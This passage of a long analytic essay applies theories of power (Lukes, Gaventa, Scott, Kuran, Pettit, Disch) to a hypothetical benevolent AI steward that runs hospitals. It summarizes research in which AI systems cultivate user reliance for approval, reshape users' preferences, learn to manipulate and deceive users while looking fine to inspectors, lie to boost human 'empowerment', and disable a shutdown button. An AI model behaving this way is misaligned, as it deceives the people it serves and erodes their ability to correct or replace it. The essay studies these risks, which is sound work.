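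By 2005, Lukes no longer thought there was a single correct list of anyone's real interests. He said that what counts as a real interest depends on what a researcher is trying to explain and has to be justified, but he still thought evidence could bear on it. According to Nussbaum, women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who joined development groups quickly stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Lukes finds this compelling if nobody else was pressuring the members. But a group can also pressure its own members, so it would help to know what happened to women who disagreed.

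Asking people whether they are content is unreliable. A survey in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. Researchers could tell something was wrong with these answers because they had other information about health. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much people would care about being able to replace their government.

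Lukes replied to Hay by giving false consciousness a more modest meaning, the effects of a power to mislead. That power includes censorship and disinformation, but also making an arrangement look natural when it could be different. Its effects are always partial. The philosopher Susan Bordo observed that many women who diet or have cosmetic surgery understand the pressures on them perfectly well, and do it because their happiness or income may depend on it. Hospital patients could likewise judge their care very well and never have had a reason to think about who could replace the steward.

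### The quiet valley

John Gaventa, who studied under Lukes, tried to meet these demands for evidence in the coalfields where Kentucky borders Tennessee. His book *Power and Powerlessness* (1982, first published in 1980) is about Clear Fork Valley, which a British company and its absentee owners had dominated for decades. The valley was rich in coal and land, but its people lived with high unemployment, malnutrition and limited schooling, and mining exposed them to black lung disease and dismemberment. Gaventa had expected rebellion in a place this unequal. He asked why most people seemed to accept the inequality, and under what conditions they began to resist.

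Gaventa looked for the answer in the valley's history. His chapters begin with how industry shaped a "company valley", then cover the labour protests that arose and were put down between 1929 and 1933, and how power relations lasted through local elections and the miners' own union. This history matters because people who look contented may have parents who protested and were defeated.

In *Beyond the prepositions* (2020), Gaventa summarizes what he found under Lukes's three headings. Over time, the elites won decisions about resources, used their position to keep issues that threatened them off the agenda, and instilled a sense of powerlessness in everyone else. Each of these made the others easier. *Power and Powerless* (2014) quotes Gaventa as writing that "Power serves to create power" and "Powerlessness serves to re-enforce powerlessness". According to Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*,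 unsigned study notes on the first chapter of Gaventa's book, repeated defeats led people to expect defeat and stop trying. The winners then had more time and money to spend on keeping challengers out and justifying their position.

To rebel, people had to undo this in roughly the reverse order. They had to see their situation as a grievance, then organize and get it onto the agenda, before they could win an open dispute. But success on one issue could give them the confidence to raise others.

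Some of the valley's quiet surely came from fear. The union struggles were often violent, and in 1969 gunmen murdered Jock Yablonski, who had tried to reform the miners' union. A court later convicted the union's president of ordering the killing. The valley is better evidence about rulers who hurt people than about a well-meaning steward. *Power, quiescence, and pollution*, a later study of how elites kept people quiet in Blackwell, Oklahoma, has the same limit. A closed smelter had left lead, zinc and cadmium in the town. People in both places had an obvious reason to complain, which the steward's patients lack.

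The lasting value of Gaventa's study may be its method. As Knowt summarizes it, a researcher should look at times when power weakened, see what people did when outside help or new opportunities arrived, and compare these people with similarly deprived groups under different rulers. If the researcher finds no mechanism of power and no sign that people would have acted differently, they should conclude that the agreement may be genuine. This answers Polsby's complaint that no evidence could count against a theory of hidden power.

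### Dissent out of sight

In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), James Scott raised a more basic doubt about whether places like the valley are as quiet as they look. He distinguished the "public transcript", what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript", what they say among themselves. Historians mostly have records of the public transcript. To recover the hidden one, Scott studied what slaves said in their quarters and what peasants said in taverns, and looked for disguised criticism in songs, jokes and rumours.

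Scott described a "thick" version of false consciousness, in which people believe in the values that justify their low position, and a "thin" version, in which they only think that position is inevitable. He found little evidence for either under slavery, serfdom or untouchability. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful. He therefore thought scholars should explain why the powerless so often believe they can win.

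Lukes replied that Scott had taken his evidence from brutal societies in which people also had places to talk unobserved. Scott held that coercion makes people less likely to accept their position inwardly, because the threat is reason enough to obey. If he was right, people might accept a gentle ruler much more deeply than a cruel one. Lukes also thought that a person could pretend and believe at once.

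Scott allowed two exceptions. People might come to accept their subordination if they could expect to rise later, or if they had nowhere left to speak freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps. A steward that could read private speech might create the second condition without locking anyone up, if people knew it could do so and became more careful about what they said.

In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, Gaventa (2018) called Scott's critique one of the most useful his book had received. Over the previous forty years, small groups in communities tightly controlled by mining companies had grown into two large organizations that fought destructive mining and unequal taxes. Other people had set up community land trusts or used direct action against mountaintop removal coal mining. Yet the valley's poverty had continued to grow, and in 2016 about 80% of voters in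 its four counties chose Donald Trump, though the area had once been mostly Democratic and unionized.

Gaventa partly agreed with Scott, accepting that someone who asks why people are quiet may underestimate their resistance. But he wrote that asking only why they resist may lead someone to romanticize small local efforts and neglect whether they change anything larger. He thought both questions were necessary, and was still puzzled that action and inaction could exist side by side.

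It also matters when the resistance began. In 2020, Gaventa wrote that either he had missed it in his earlier research or it had emerged since. If it was there all along, he had mistaken hidden dissent for acceptance, as Scott suspected. If it came later, the earlier acceptance may have been real and then ended, which his theory allows. The two large organizations fit the second reading better. But in the version of his remarks published in 2019, he describes resistance in the region as both historical and present, so each reading is probably partly right. If a trained researcher could not be sure after spending years in one valley, a visitor to the steward's hospitals would have little chance of telling whether the contentment there was real.

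### How East Germans surprised each other

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used the concept in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe had surprised almost everyone, and developed it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

In Kuran's model, each person will oppose the government openly once enough others do. He imagined ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100% of the population. The first person protests whatever the others do, which makes 10%. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so no one joins. Suppose the second person then has a bad day at an office and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins, which makes 20% and brings in the third person, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Before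 anyone protested, the society would have looked the same with either threshold, because the only difference was in one person's private feelings.

East Germany had seemed stable. In local elections in May 1989, officials reported almost 99% support for the ruling party's list, a figure they had inflated by fraud. That autumn, the crowds at the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from week to week, and on 9 November the Berlin Wall opened. In a free election the next March, the renamed ruling party won about 16% of the vote. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Wall opened, in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them and only 5% said they had expected it.

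This supports Scott more than Lukes, since people who hide their wants still have them. But it is hard to know how many East Germans had opposed the government before 1989, because, as Kuran noted, people have reasons to exaggerate how much they had disliked a regime once it has fallen. Some East Germans had probably been fairly content and changed their minds that autumn.

Under the steward, the social pressure could come from neighbours. A nurse whose colleagues all seem to love the hospitals might hide her doubts for fear of seeming ungrateful, and her colleagues might be doing the same. A steward that read their private messages would know this before any of them did. It could publish the number of doubters, which might start a campaign to restrict it. Or it could notice that the second person was having trouble at an office and fix the problem, which would leave her grateful and keep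 her threshold at 20.

### What a single steward would do to the tests

Gaventa's method and Scott's evidence suggest four tests. Each depends on something outside the ruler's control, such as a neighbouring town or a conversation the ruler cannot hear.

Comparison worked for Crenson because he could compare Gary with neighboring East Chicago. If a steward governed the whole world, people could compare their society only with past ones, which differed from it in almost every other way too. The steward could vary its methods by region, but that would only allow comparisons between kinds of stewardship.

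Waiting for power to weaken has a different drawback. If the steward failed for a month, the hospitals would fail with it, and people would demand its return to keep patients alive. We could learn from their demand how much they depended on the steward, but not whether they would have chosen that dependence.

Outside alternatives are also hard to interpret. The Beijing students who read foreign news became more critical of their government, but Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that access to West German television made East Germans more satisfied with their regime, probably because they watched it mainly for entertainment. Contact with an alternative can itself produce contentment, so it matters what people see and how they use it.

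The steward could compare private with public speech better than any researcher has. It could truthfully report that the two matched, but nobody else could check this without reading everyone's messages too. People who trusted the steward completely might go on speaking freely in private, but those who had doubts would be the most likely to stop.

| Test | What it requires | Would this exist under one worldwide steward that can read private speech? |
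|---|---|---|
| Compare similar communities | A community with similar people and problems but a different ruler | No, unless some places stayed outside the steward's rule |
| Watch what happens when power weakens | A period in which people can act without the ruler's influence and without disaster | Hardly, because essential services would weaken at the same time |
| Expose people to outside alternatives | A working alternative, and information about it that the ruler does not supply | Only in old records and memories, unless people kept a human-run alternative going |
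| Compare private with public speech | Places to talk unobserved, and an investigator whom people trust | The steward could make the comparison, but people who knew it was reading might hide their doubts, and nobody could check its report independently |

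## Could an AI gain this power without intending to?

Even if one of those tests showed that a steward had produced its citizens' contentment, the steward might not have intended to. It could gain power over what people notice and want as a side effect of being helpful. Lukes doubts that a machine can have such power at all.

### Lukes's doubt about machines

In the preface published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes says that when we talk about social power, we mean the power of individual or collective agents, not of structures, machines or algorithms. We hold the powerful responsible, and we assume that their power advances their interests. He relies on a 2025 argument by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who think it "fundamentally misconceived" to expect large AI models to become intelligent agents. They compare the models to printing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people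 organize what other people know. They argue that an agent can tell truth from falsehood, revise its picture of the world in light of new evidence, and form new goals, while large models only summarize and recombine what people have written. Lukes adds that the models also lack independent moral judgement, the ability to tell what is right from what is merely customary.

Part of this argument was hard to maintain by late 2026. AI agents were finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Such work is hard to describe as only summarizing. These results don't show whether the agents have goals of their own or moral judgement. But the steward is assumed to want people to flourish and to act on that wish, so it would count as an agent.

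Lukes's own theory also requires less intent than his preface suggests. In 1974, he argued that groups and institutions can exercise power, even unconsciously. One of his examples was a drug company selling a dangerous drug without knowing the danger. He thought the company exercises power over the public if it could have found out, but not if nobody could have known at the time. By this standard, a steward would have few excuses, since it could learn more about its effects on people than any company could. Even in the preface, Lukes says that power may exist without anyone deliberately exercising it.

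People who think only humans can hold power could attribute an AI's influence to whoever built or runs it. That explanation works for today's chatbots, which companies own, but less well for an AI steward that nobody runs.

### How reliance can pay for itself

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. Researchers have often proposed such systems, called oracles, as a safe kind of AI because people can always ignore the advice. Oberman's everyday example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver has the same goals but could not find the way alone.

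The model follows one number, *ε*, which is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, the person acts on the advice with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The share then changes:

new *ε* = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*)

The first term is the old reliance that remains after a fraction *δ* has faded. The second is new reliance, where *η* is how strongly the AI's latest message encourages dependence, for instance by flattering the user, and 1 − *ε* is the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. Growth therefore slows as reliance approaches 100%.

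In each round, the AI either gives the most useful answer it can, which builds no reliance, or sends a slightly less useful message that cultivates reliance. Its only reward is the user's approval. Cultivating reliance immediately lowers approval by *c*. But people who already rely on the AI question it less and rate the same answer higher, so approval also rises by *α* for each unit of *ε*. The AI gives somewhat less weight to later approval, with each round counting *γ* times as much as the one before.

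Cultivating reliance is therefore an investment. The first such message raises *ε* by *η*, which adds *αη* to the next round's approval and a fading amount to every round after that. If the relationship has no end date, these gains exceed the cost when *γ* is above a threshold of patience:

*γ*\* = *c* / (*αη* + *c*(1 − *δ*))

Oberman works through a case in which reliance doesn't fade, with an approval gain of 1, a cost of 0.1, growth of 0.01 and a discount of 0.95. The discount is above the threshold of about 0.909, so this AI is patient enough to cultivate reliance, but the session must also be long enough. Its first cultivating message costs 0.1 and brings an extra 0.01 of approval in each later round, before discounting. In a session of 15 rounds, the extra approval from the 14 later rounds totals about 0.097, which is less than the cost. In a session of 16 rounds, it totals about 0.102.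 The best policy is to answer plainly throughout a 15-round session but to begin a 16-round session by cultivating reliance.

If the sessions never ended, Oberman's formulas imply that the same AI would cultivate for 64 rounds and then stop, when about 47% of the person's behaviour followed its advice. With a discount of 0.99, it would continue until about 90% did.

The AI in the model is not rewarded for gaining power. It calculates the best policy, but a real system would not have to. If its developers trained it on approval over long relationships, training would strengthen any habits of speech that happened to build reliance.

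The result depends on *α*, the extra approval that reliance brings, which Oberman assumes without measuring. If reliance brought none, the AI would never cultivate, however patient it was. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

### What a cap and a reset can do

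Oberman measures a person's power by what they could still secure whatever the AI said. In the simplest version of the model, the person chooses each day between a hard task they value and an easy one they don't, and the AI steers them towards the easy one. The share of value they can no longer guarantee is then exactly *ε*. If the AI always recommended the hard task, they would lose no value in practice, but they could guarantee just as little if it changed its advice. Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee." A well-meaning steward's good intentions wouldn't restore it either.

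A safety check before release does not help, because the AI's influence starts near zero and grows afterwards. No single message looks dangerous either, because how far each one can change a person's behaviour is limited by how much that person already relies on the AI. Oberman considers two limits that still apply after release.

A cap holds *ε* below a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. This limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, but the general bound is loose. With a discount of 0.95, the bound is uninformative unless the cap is below 5%. The AI still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap. A reset returns *ε* to zero after a set number of rounds. In the worked case, a reset every 15 rounds removes the AI's reason to build reliance, because it never has time to make up for what it gives up by doing so.

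Neither limit undoes what the AI has already steered people into or restores skills they have lost through disuse. Both also have drawbacks, since a cap blocks good advice along with bad, and an adviser that forgets its patients every fortnight advises them less well.

Either would be hard to apply to the steward. Wiping its memory would not make the nurses forget ten years of good advice, and Oberman notes that a reset does little if people start each session already trusting the AI. A cap must come from outside the relationship, but the people who enforce it use the AI too. The training bill was an attempt at a cap, since it would have kept some hospitals run by humans, but the voters who rejected it had been taking the steward's advice for years.

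### Do people reward an AI for this?

The best evidence on whether people approve of such influence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude itself to rate the conversations, and in a check against human raters, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale.

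They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But the researchers point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, roughly 5% of those about society and culture or about health, and less than 1% of those about software.

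The AI seldom pushed its views on anyone. People asked it whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them or what they should write, and they rarely disagreed with the answer. It encouraged false beliefs mostly by agreeing with what people already thought.

In separate data on user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average. This fits Oberman's assumption that reliance earns approval, but doesn't test that assumption, because nobody compared how reliant and independent users rated the same answer. Risky conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and who leaves feedback may have changed.

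In a few cases, the harm was visible. Some people acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed. Others sent a partner or relative a message it had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which someone's value judgements had become distorted, but they could identify one only if the person recognized the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values an AI had changed without their noticing, as in the third face of power, would see nothing to regret. Finding no cases is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

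Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as a loss of power only if people needed that skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. People who use satellite navigation can no longer steer by the stars, but this doesn't leave them worse off. Running a hospital may seem just as dispensable while people are happy with the steward. If they ever wanted to dismiss the steward, though, they would need that skill to act on their values.

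### An AI that changes the wants it serves

Oberman's model covers how much advice people follow but leaves changes in their preferences to future work, so it stops at the second face of power. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) had already modelled such changes in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They point out that developers usually train AI as if people's preferences were fixed, although the AI may change them. In their model, the AI's actions can change the person who evaluates them.

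Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If being left alone counts as zero, the AI breaks even after two rounds, is 100 points ahead after three and 800 ahead after ten. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each made according to his views at the time, will make him a conspiracy theorist whenever it expects more than two rounds. It does this because changing Bob produces the highest total, without having any interest in conspiracy theories.

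A steward that maximized public satisfaction year by year would face a similar choice if some citizens were unhappy that nobody could take over the hospitals from it. It could train administrators, which would cost money every year, or it could help these citizens stop worrying, which might annoy them at first but then satisfy them permanently.

Choosing more carefully whose judgement the AI should serve may not fix this. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities and found a problem with each.

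| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards influence even more |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old wants, including mistaken ones |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
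| The person at each moment, with the AI forbidden to change how their wants develop | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| The person at the next moment only | Makes the AI less capable, and still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often allows the AI only to do nothing |

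Good and bad influence can also look the same in the mathematics. Suppose Bob hated exercise, and his AI got him to try running, which he came to love. The numbers could be the same, yet most people would be glad for him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept an overcautious AI or make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. They think the model could be extended from one person to the combined preferences of a society, but they didn't do this.

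Bob is an invented case, but later work found similar behaviour in real language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users for better ratings, though nobody had asked them to. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an inspector who tested the models on ordinary users would probably have found nothing wrong. Extra safety training helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. Real people might react differently from simulated ones.

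### Staying able to say stop

Perhaps an AI may influence people as long as they remain able to turn it off when they should. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, tried to define this exactly, using the example of a chatbot that developers have trained to keep people talking. They set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would be better off with the AI turned off.
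- **Caution:** turning the AI off at any point would not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline.

They proved that an AI meeting all three conditions does the person no harm on average. Vigilance is their safeguard against undue influence. Together with caution, it prevents an AI from avoiding shutdown by threatening, lying or withholding information.

The Caution condition is meant to prevent an AI from escaping shutdown by becoming indispensable. After ten years, the steward fails this condition because the hospitals can no longer run without it. It would still obey an order to leave, and citizens who rightly kept it on would still be vigilant. Nobody planned this dependence, and a test of only the steward's obedience and honesty would miss it.

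Carey and Everitt admit that their conditions do not rule out other manipulation. An AI could influence people's moods, their preferences or their instructions about other matters, provided it did enough good for people to want to keep it. In their example, it cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Similarly, a steward that had met all three conditions from the start could run excellent hospitals and still persuade people to drop small limits on its mandate.

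The conditions are also hard to apply. Judging whether people are vigilant requires knowing what is good for them by their own values, and an AI that knew this could act on it without instructions. If the AI has changed those values, Carroll's problem returns, because people may be vigilant by their new values but not by their old ones. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan in front of the person.

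### An AI that tries to protect people's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an AI that would try to keep people able to reach a wide range of goals, whether or not anyone currently holds them. This avoids the question of what people want. Someone who can choose with certainty among four outcomes has two bits of power, and someone who can choose among eight has three. The AI would add up this power across everyone and over time, giving extra weight to the people who have least.

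This looks like a good answer to the problem of adaptive preferences. If citizens stopped wanting to run their hospitals, the AI would still count the ability to do so as part of their power. The AI would therefore gain nothing by changing their wants merely to make them easier to satisfy.

Heitzig and Potham expect that such an AI could choose to give people false beliefs about each other when the truth would make people's goals harder to reach, though they have not analysed this hypothesis formally. Suppose a course for hospital administrators needs 500 students, and nurses will sign up only if they expect it to fill. The course fails if the steward truthfully reports that 40 have joined, but fills if it says that 480 have. Filling the course would give the public the means to replace the steward, so the steward's objective favours the lie. But people who learned of the lie could no longer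 trust the steward when it told them how many of their neighbours were discontented.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the AI predicts. They are not sure such side effects are bad, because the side effects occur only when they increase people's total power as the AI measures it.

The objective also conflicts with the right to dissolve the steward. In a simple model with one person, a pause button and a destroy button, Heitzig and Potham found that the AI would usually disable the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It would usually leave the pause button working, unless the person would lose too much power during a pause. In the hospital case, people would lose a great deal, so a steward with this objective might refuse even to be paused, in order to empower the same people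 who wanted to correct it.

One of the proposed changes that could reduce dependence is to make the AI assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random, or even against people's power. An AI that planned for this would have its own reason to keep human administrators in training.

### Losing influence when nobody takes it

An AI can also become more powerful without making people weaker. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes takeover from disempowerment, asking what each means and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. The gap between AI and people could widen by accident. In Heitzig and Potham's example, an AI that does research and shares all its findings may still gain more than people do, because only the AI can understand some of the findings.

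*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever sought power. Economies, cultures and states serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply most of what people now supply, that need disappears, and votes and purchases probably lose influence too.

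Their account of culture comes closest to the third face of power. Until now, ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so when they badly harmed a community, they tended to disappear with it. This limit weakens once AI can create, choose and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues accept that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so the change is difficult to judge from inside and might even look like progress. They compare it with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now produce more elaborate work and reach wider audiences than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

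Kulveit and colleagues also describe how people stop learning a skill once they expect machines to take it over, which makes machines more likely to do so. The hospital training courses that closed for lack of applicants fit this pattern. The steward didn't close them, and each young person who chose another career made a sensible decision.

This argument about the future has no measurements to show how fast such a process would go or whether it has begun. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. That objection matters less for the steward, which is superintelligent by assumption.

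A more relevant doubt is that a sole steward would have no rivals. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies and governments replace people because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. Without that pressure, the steward could keep people in jobs that it does better, but it still wouldn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. The steward could staff a hospital without any trained human administrators, so it would train some only because it thought people ought to have them.

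## If every government shapes opinion, what would make a steward's influence wrong?

A steward that knowingly changes people's wants for their own good is harder to judge than one that changes them by accident, which could at least say that it meant no harm.

Suppose some children are afraid of wards run by a machine. They hide their symptoms and reach hospital late, and about thirty of them die each year. The steward writes a school lesson that takes children round a ward and answers their questions truthfully. The fear fades and the deaths stop. Twenty years later, hardly anyone who took the lesson can see why people would want to run a hospital themselves. The steward expected this and thought it a minor loss compared with the lives saved.

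Every government that runs schools teaches children about its own institutions, often less truthfully and for worse reasons than the steward does. So if the steward's lesson is wrong, shaping what people want can't be the only reason.

### Power that does people good

Lukes's 1974 definition of power, which he later withdrew, covered only influence against people's interests, so it doesn't seem to include a lesson that saves thirty children a year. He saw the difficulty at the time, and considered two answers to the question of whether anyone could exercise power over people in their own real interests.

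One answer is that such power can exist for a while but ends once people recognize that it served them. For example, a boy whose parents make him see a dentist is under their power until he is glad they did. The other answer is that people have a real interest in their own autonomy, so controlling someone who objects can't be in that person's real interests. Lukes found the appeal to autonomy attractive, but thought it would turn nearly all influence into power. He preferred the first answer. But any ruler can claim that its subjects will be grateful one day, and Lukes warned that this answer could look like a "paternalist licence for tyranny".

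The appeal to autonomy, as Lukes states it, would not apply to the school lesson anyway, because it covers people who object or resist, and the children enjoy the lesson.

His safeguard against tyranny was relative autonomy from the ruler. The steward could try to arrange this by leaving the lesson out of one school in twenty. If students there grew up just as uninterested in running hospitals, the lesson was probably not the cause. But those schools would lose about three children every two years. The comparison would also test only the lesson, not the steward's influence as a whole, because students in every school would have been talking to the steward since they learned to speak.

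In 2005, Lukes distinguished several things that "interests" could mean, including what people prefer, what anyone needs whatever their plans (such as health and shelter), and whatever makes up a worthwhile life. The lesson serves people's preferences well, since nobody minds it, and serves their health very well. People have always disagreed about whether a life is worse without any part in running one's own society, and Lukes does not settle the question.

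Lukes cites two writers to show how power over others can be good for them. Thomas Wartenberg pointed to parents, teachers and therapists who use power to make someone else more capable, and Richard Sennett argued that depending on others need not be shameful. Lukes reserved the word "domination" for power that constrains people's choices by impeding them from living as their own nature and judgement dictate. This suggests comparing the steward with a good driving instructor, whose pupils end up able to drive without one. The steward's lesson frees children from a fear that distorted their judgement of hospitals, but it also leaves them less likely to ask whether they could manage without the steward.

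Lukes took the phrase about nature and judgement from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who noticed that kindness can give one person power over another. A man may feel so bound by a service that he "would rather please his benefactor than himself". Spinoza thought this hold lasted only as long as the hope or fear behind it. The steward's patients will hope for treatment as long as they can fall ill, so on Spinoza's view its hold over them could last just as long.

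Lukes's account stops working when the ruler has partly shaped people's own judgement. He faced a version of this problem in 1974, when he asked whether rational persuasion is a form of power and was inclined to answer both yes and no. If the steward gives a nurse good reasons to drop a demand, it has caused her to change her mind, but she has also freely accepted the reasons. He saw no way to resolve this. The question matters a great deal for a steward because the chatbots in the persuasion experiments changed people's minds mostly by giving them information.

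### A kind master is still a master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit revived republicanism, an old tradition unrelated to the American party. It holds that people are free only if nobody could stop them at will from doing what they want, whereas a more familiar view requires only that nobody actually does. So Pettit would not ask whether the lesson did any good. In his 2025 preface for Circus Bazaar, Lukes sums up republican freedom as "Doors are open and the doorkeepers are restrained."

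Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's idea to superintelligence. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers had control, they might, if we were lucky, "decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow argues that a pet with a kind owner and the run of the house is still a pet. Making sure the machines are kind, which is what most people who worry about this focus on, would therefore not change our status.

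By Pettit's definition, which Sparrow quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A democratic law can therefore interfere with people without dominating them, as long as they can effectively contest it. Sparrow adds that people who remain unconvinced by a government's reasons must be able to check it, as a last resort by overthrowing it.

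Pettit counts manipulation and covert control of the agenda as interference. A truthful lesson may not be manipulation, but the steward could have written a very different one, and few people would have been able to notice.

The steward could reply that it would obey a vote to withdraw the lesson or to dissolve the steward itself. Sparrow considers a similar case, an AI that acts only after asking people what they want and listening to them. He thinks a superintelligence could get round any limit people set, so it would keep to the limit only because it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, presumably because its design meant it could never want to. Sparrow concedes that such a machine pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits. He doubts that anyone could build it, and warns that making an AI's motives permanent could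 also make its mistakes about people's interests permanent.

So the republican verdict depends on why the steward obeys. If it could refuse but chooses not to, it dominates people even when it does nothing. This is a strong objection to having a steward at all. Sparrow concludes that fear of superintelligence is a reason to reconsider AI research, although he allows that in some circumstances we might have to agree to become an AI's pets. The objection is less useful to someone who already lives under a steward and has to decide about the lesson, because the steward would dominate its people just as much if it had never written one.

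The standard has a second weakness when it is applied to the shaping of wants. It requires the steward to follow people's interests as they judge them, but the lesson changes how they judge. After twenty years of the lesson, a steward could leave human administration out of its plans and still meet the standard, because its citizens would no longer judge human administration to be in their interest.

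Pettit's "eyeball test" has the same problem. The test is based on the idea that people in a free society can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow notes that it measures whether people feel dominated. It shows whether they actually are dominated only if they have an accurate sense of their relationships. He expects people to flatter a superintelligence to keep it friendly. But children who took the lesson would look into the ward's cameras cheerfully, and the lesson could be the reason they feel at ease.

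Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that the ideal of republican freedom contains a contradiction. To avoid domination by the government, the people must be powerful enough to resist it, but that much power also lets them dominate any individual. In the hospital case, a majority strong enough to dissolve the steward overnight could also end every dialysis patient's treatment. Those patients would then depend on their neighbours' goodwill instead of the machine's.

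### Does anyone learn to object?

Lisa Disch, an American political theorist, would not blame the lesson for shaping what children want. Disch (2011) starts from a conflict she calls "the dilemma of democratic competence". Researchers expect a democracy to respond to what its citizens want, but they also find that people's preferences depend on context. Disch faults the researchers' expectation, not the citizens. In her view, politicians and movements help to create groups that can hold an opinion together, rather than simply passing on opinions that people already hold.

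Disch told Gentile Fusillo in *Seeing Like a Representative* (2022) that the slogan "we are the 99%" worked this way, by naming a conflict and giving people a place in it. To judge a political system, she therefore asks which groups it mobilizes, which it pushes to the margins and whether there is a pattern, rather than how closely its laws match public opinion. Her measure of legitimacy is reflexivity, her term for roughly how well the whole system brings out objections to what is done in people's name.

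By this standard, we should look at what surrounds the lesson. The steward publishes waiting times and asks patients to rate their care, which makes patients a group with shared complaints and a way to press them. Nothing it does brings together people who might want to run a hospital. If nothing else in the society does either, the silence about human administrators counts against the system, even if every citizen is sincerely content.

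This seems to me... 

Thousands of complaints to the steward might begin with words like these and go on to the food, the parking or the visiting hours. A steward trying to score well on a count of objections could set up patients' councils to encourage such complaints, and the count would look good. To see what was missing, we would have to decide which objections matter most, and we can't do that by counting complaints.

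Representatives should respond to interests that they themselves help to create, which *Constituency Deliberation* calls the "constituency paradox". Some theorists try to escape it by separating representatives who educate people from those who manipulate them. *Constituency Deliberation* argues that nobody can tell the two apart empirically, and that requiring competition between elites or challenges from the public doesn't solve the problem either. The lesson shows how hard it is to separate education from manipulation, since it gives children true information and also leaves them easier to govern.

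Disch told Gentile Fusillo that her standard rests on a belief in broadly inclusive democracy, which she calls a commitment, not a theory. She has sat on the city council of Ann Arbor, Michigan, since 2020, and says she must often work against her constituents' interests for the sake of future residents or people priced out of the city. The steward could defend the lesson in much the same way, by saying it is for children who would otherwise die.

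### Leaving every option open

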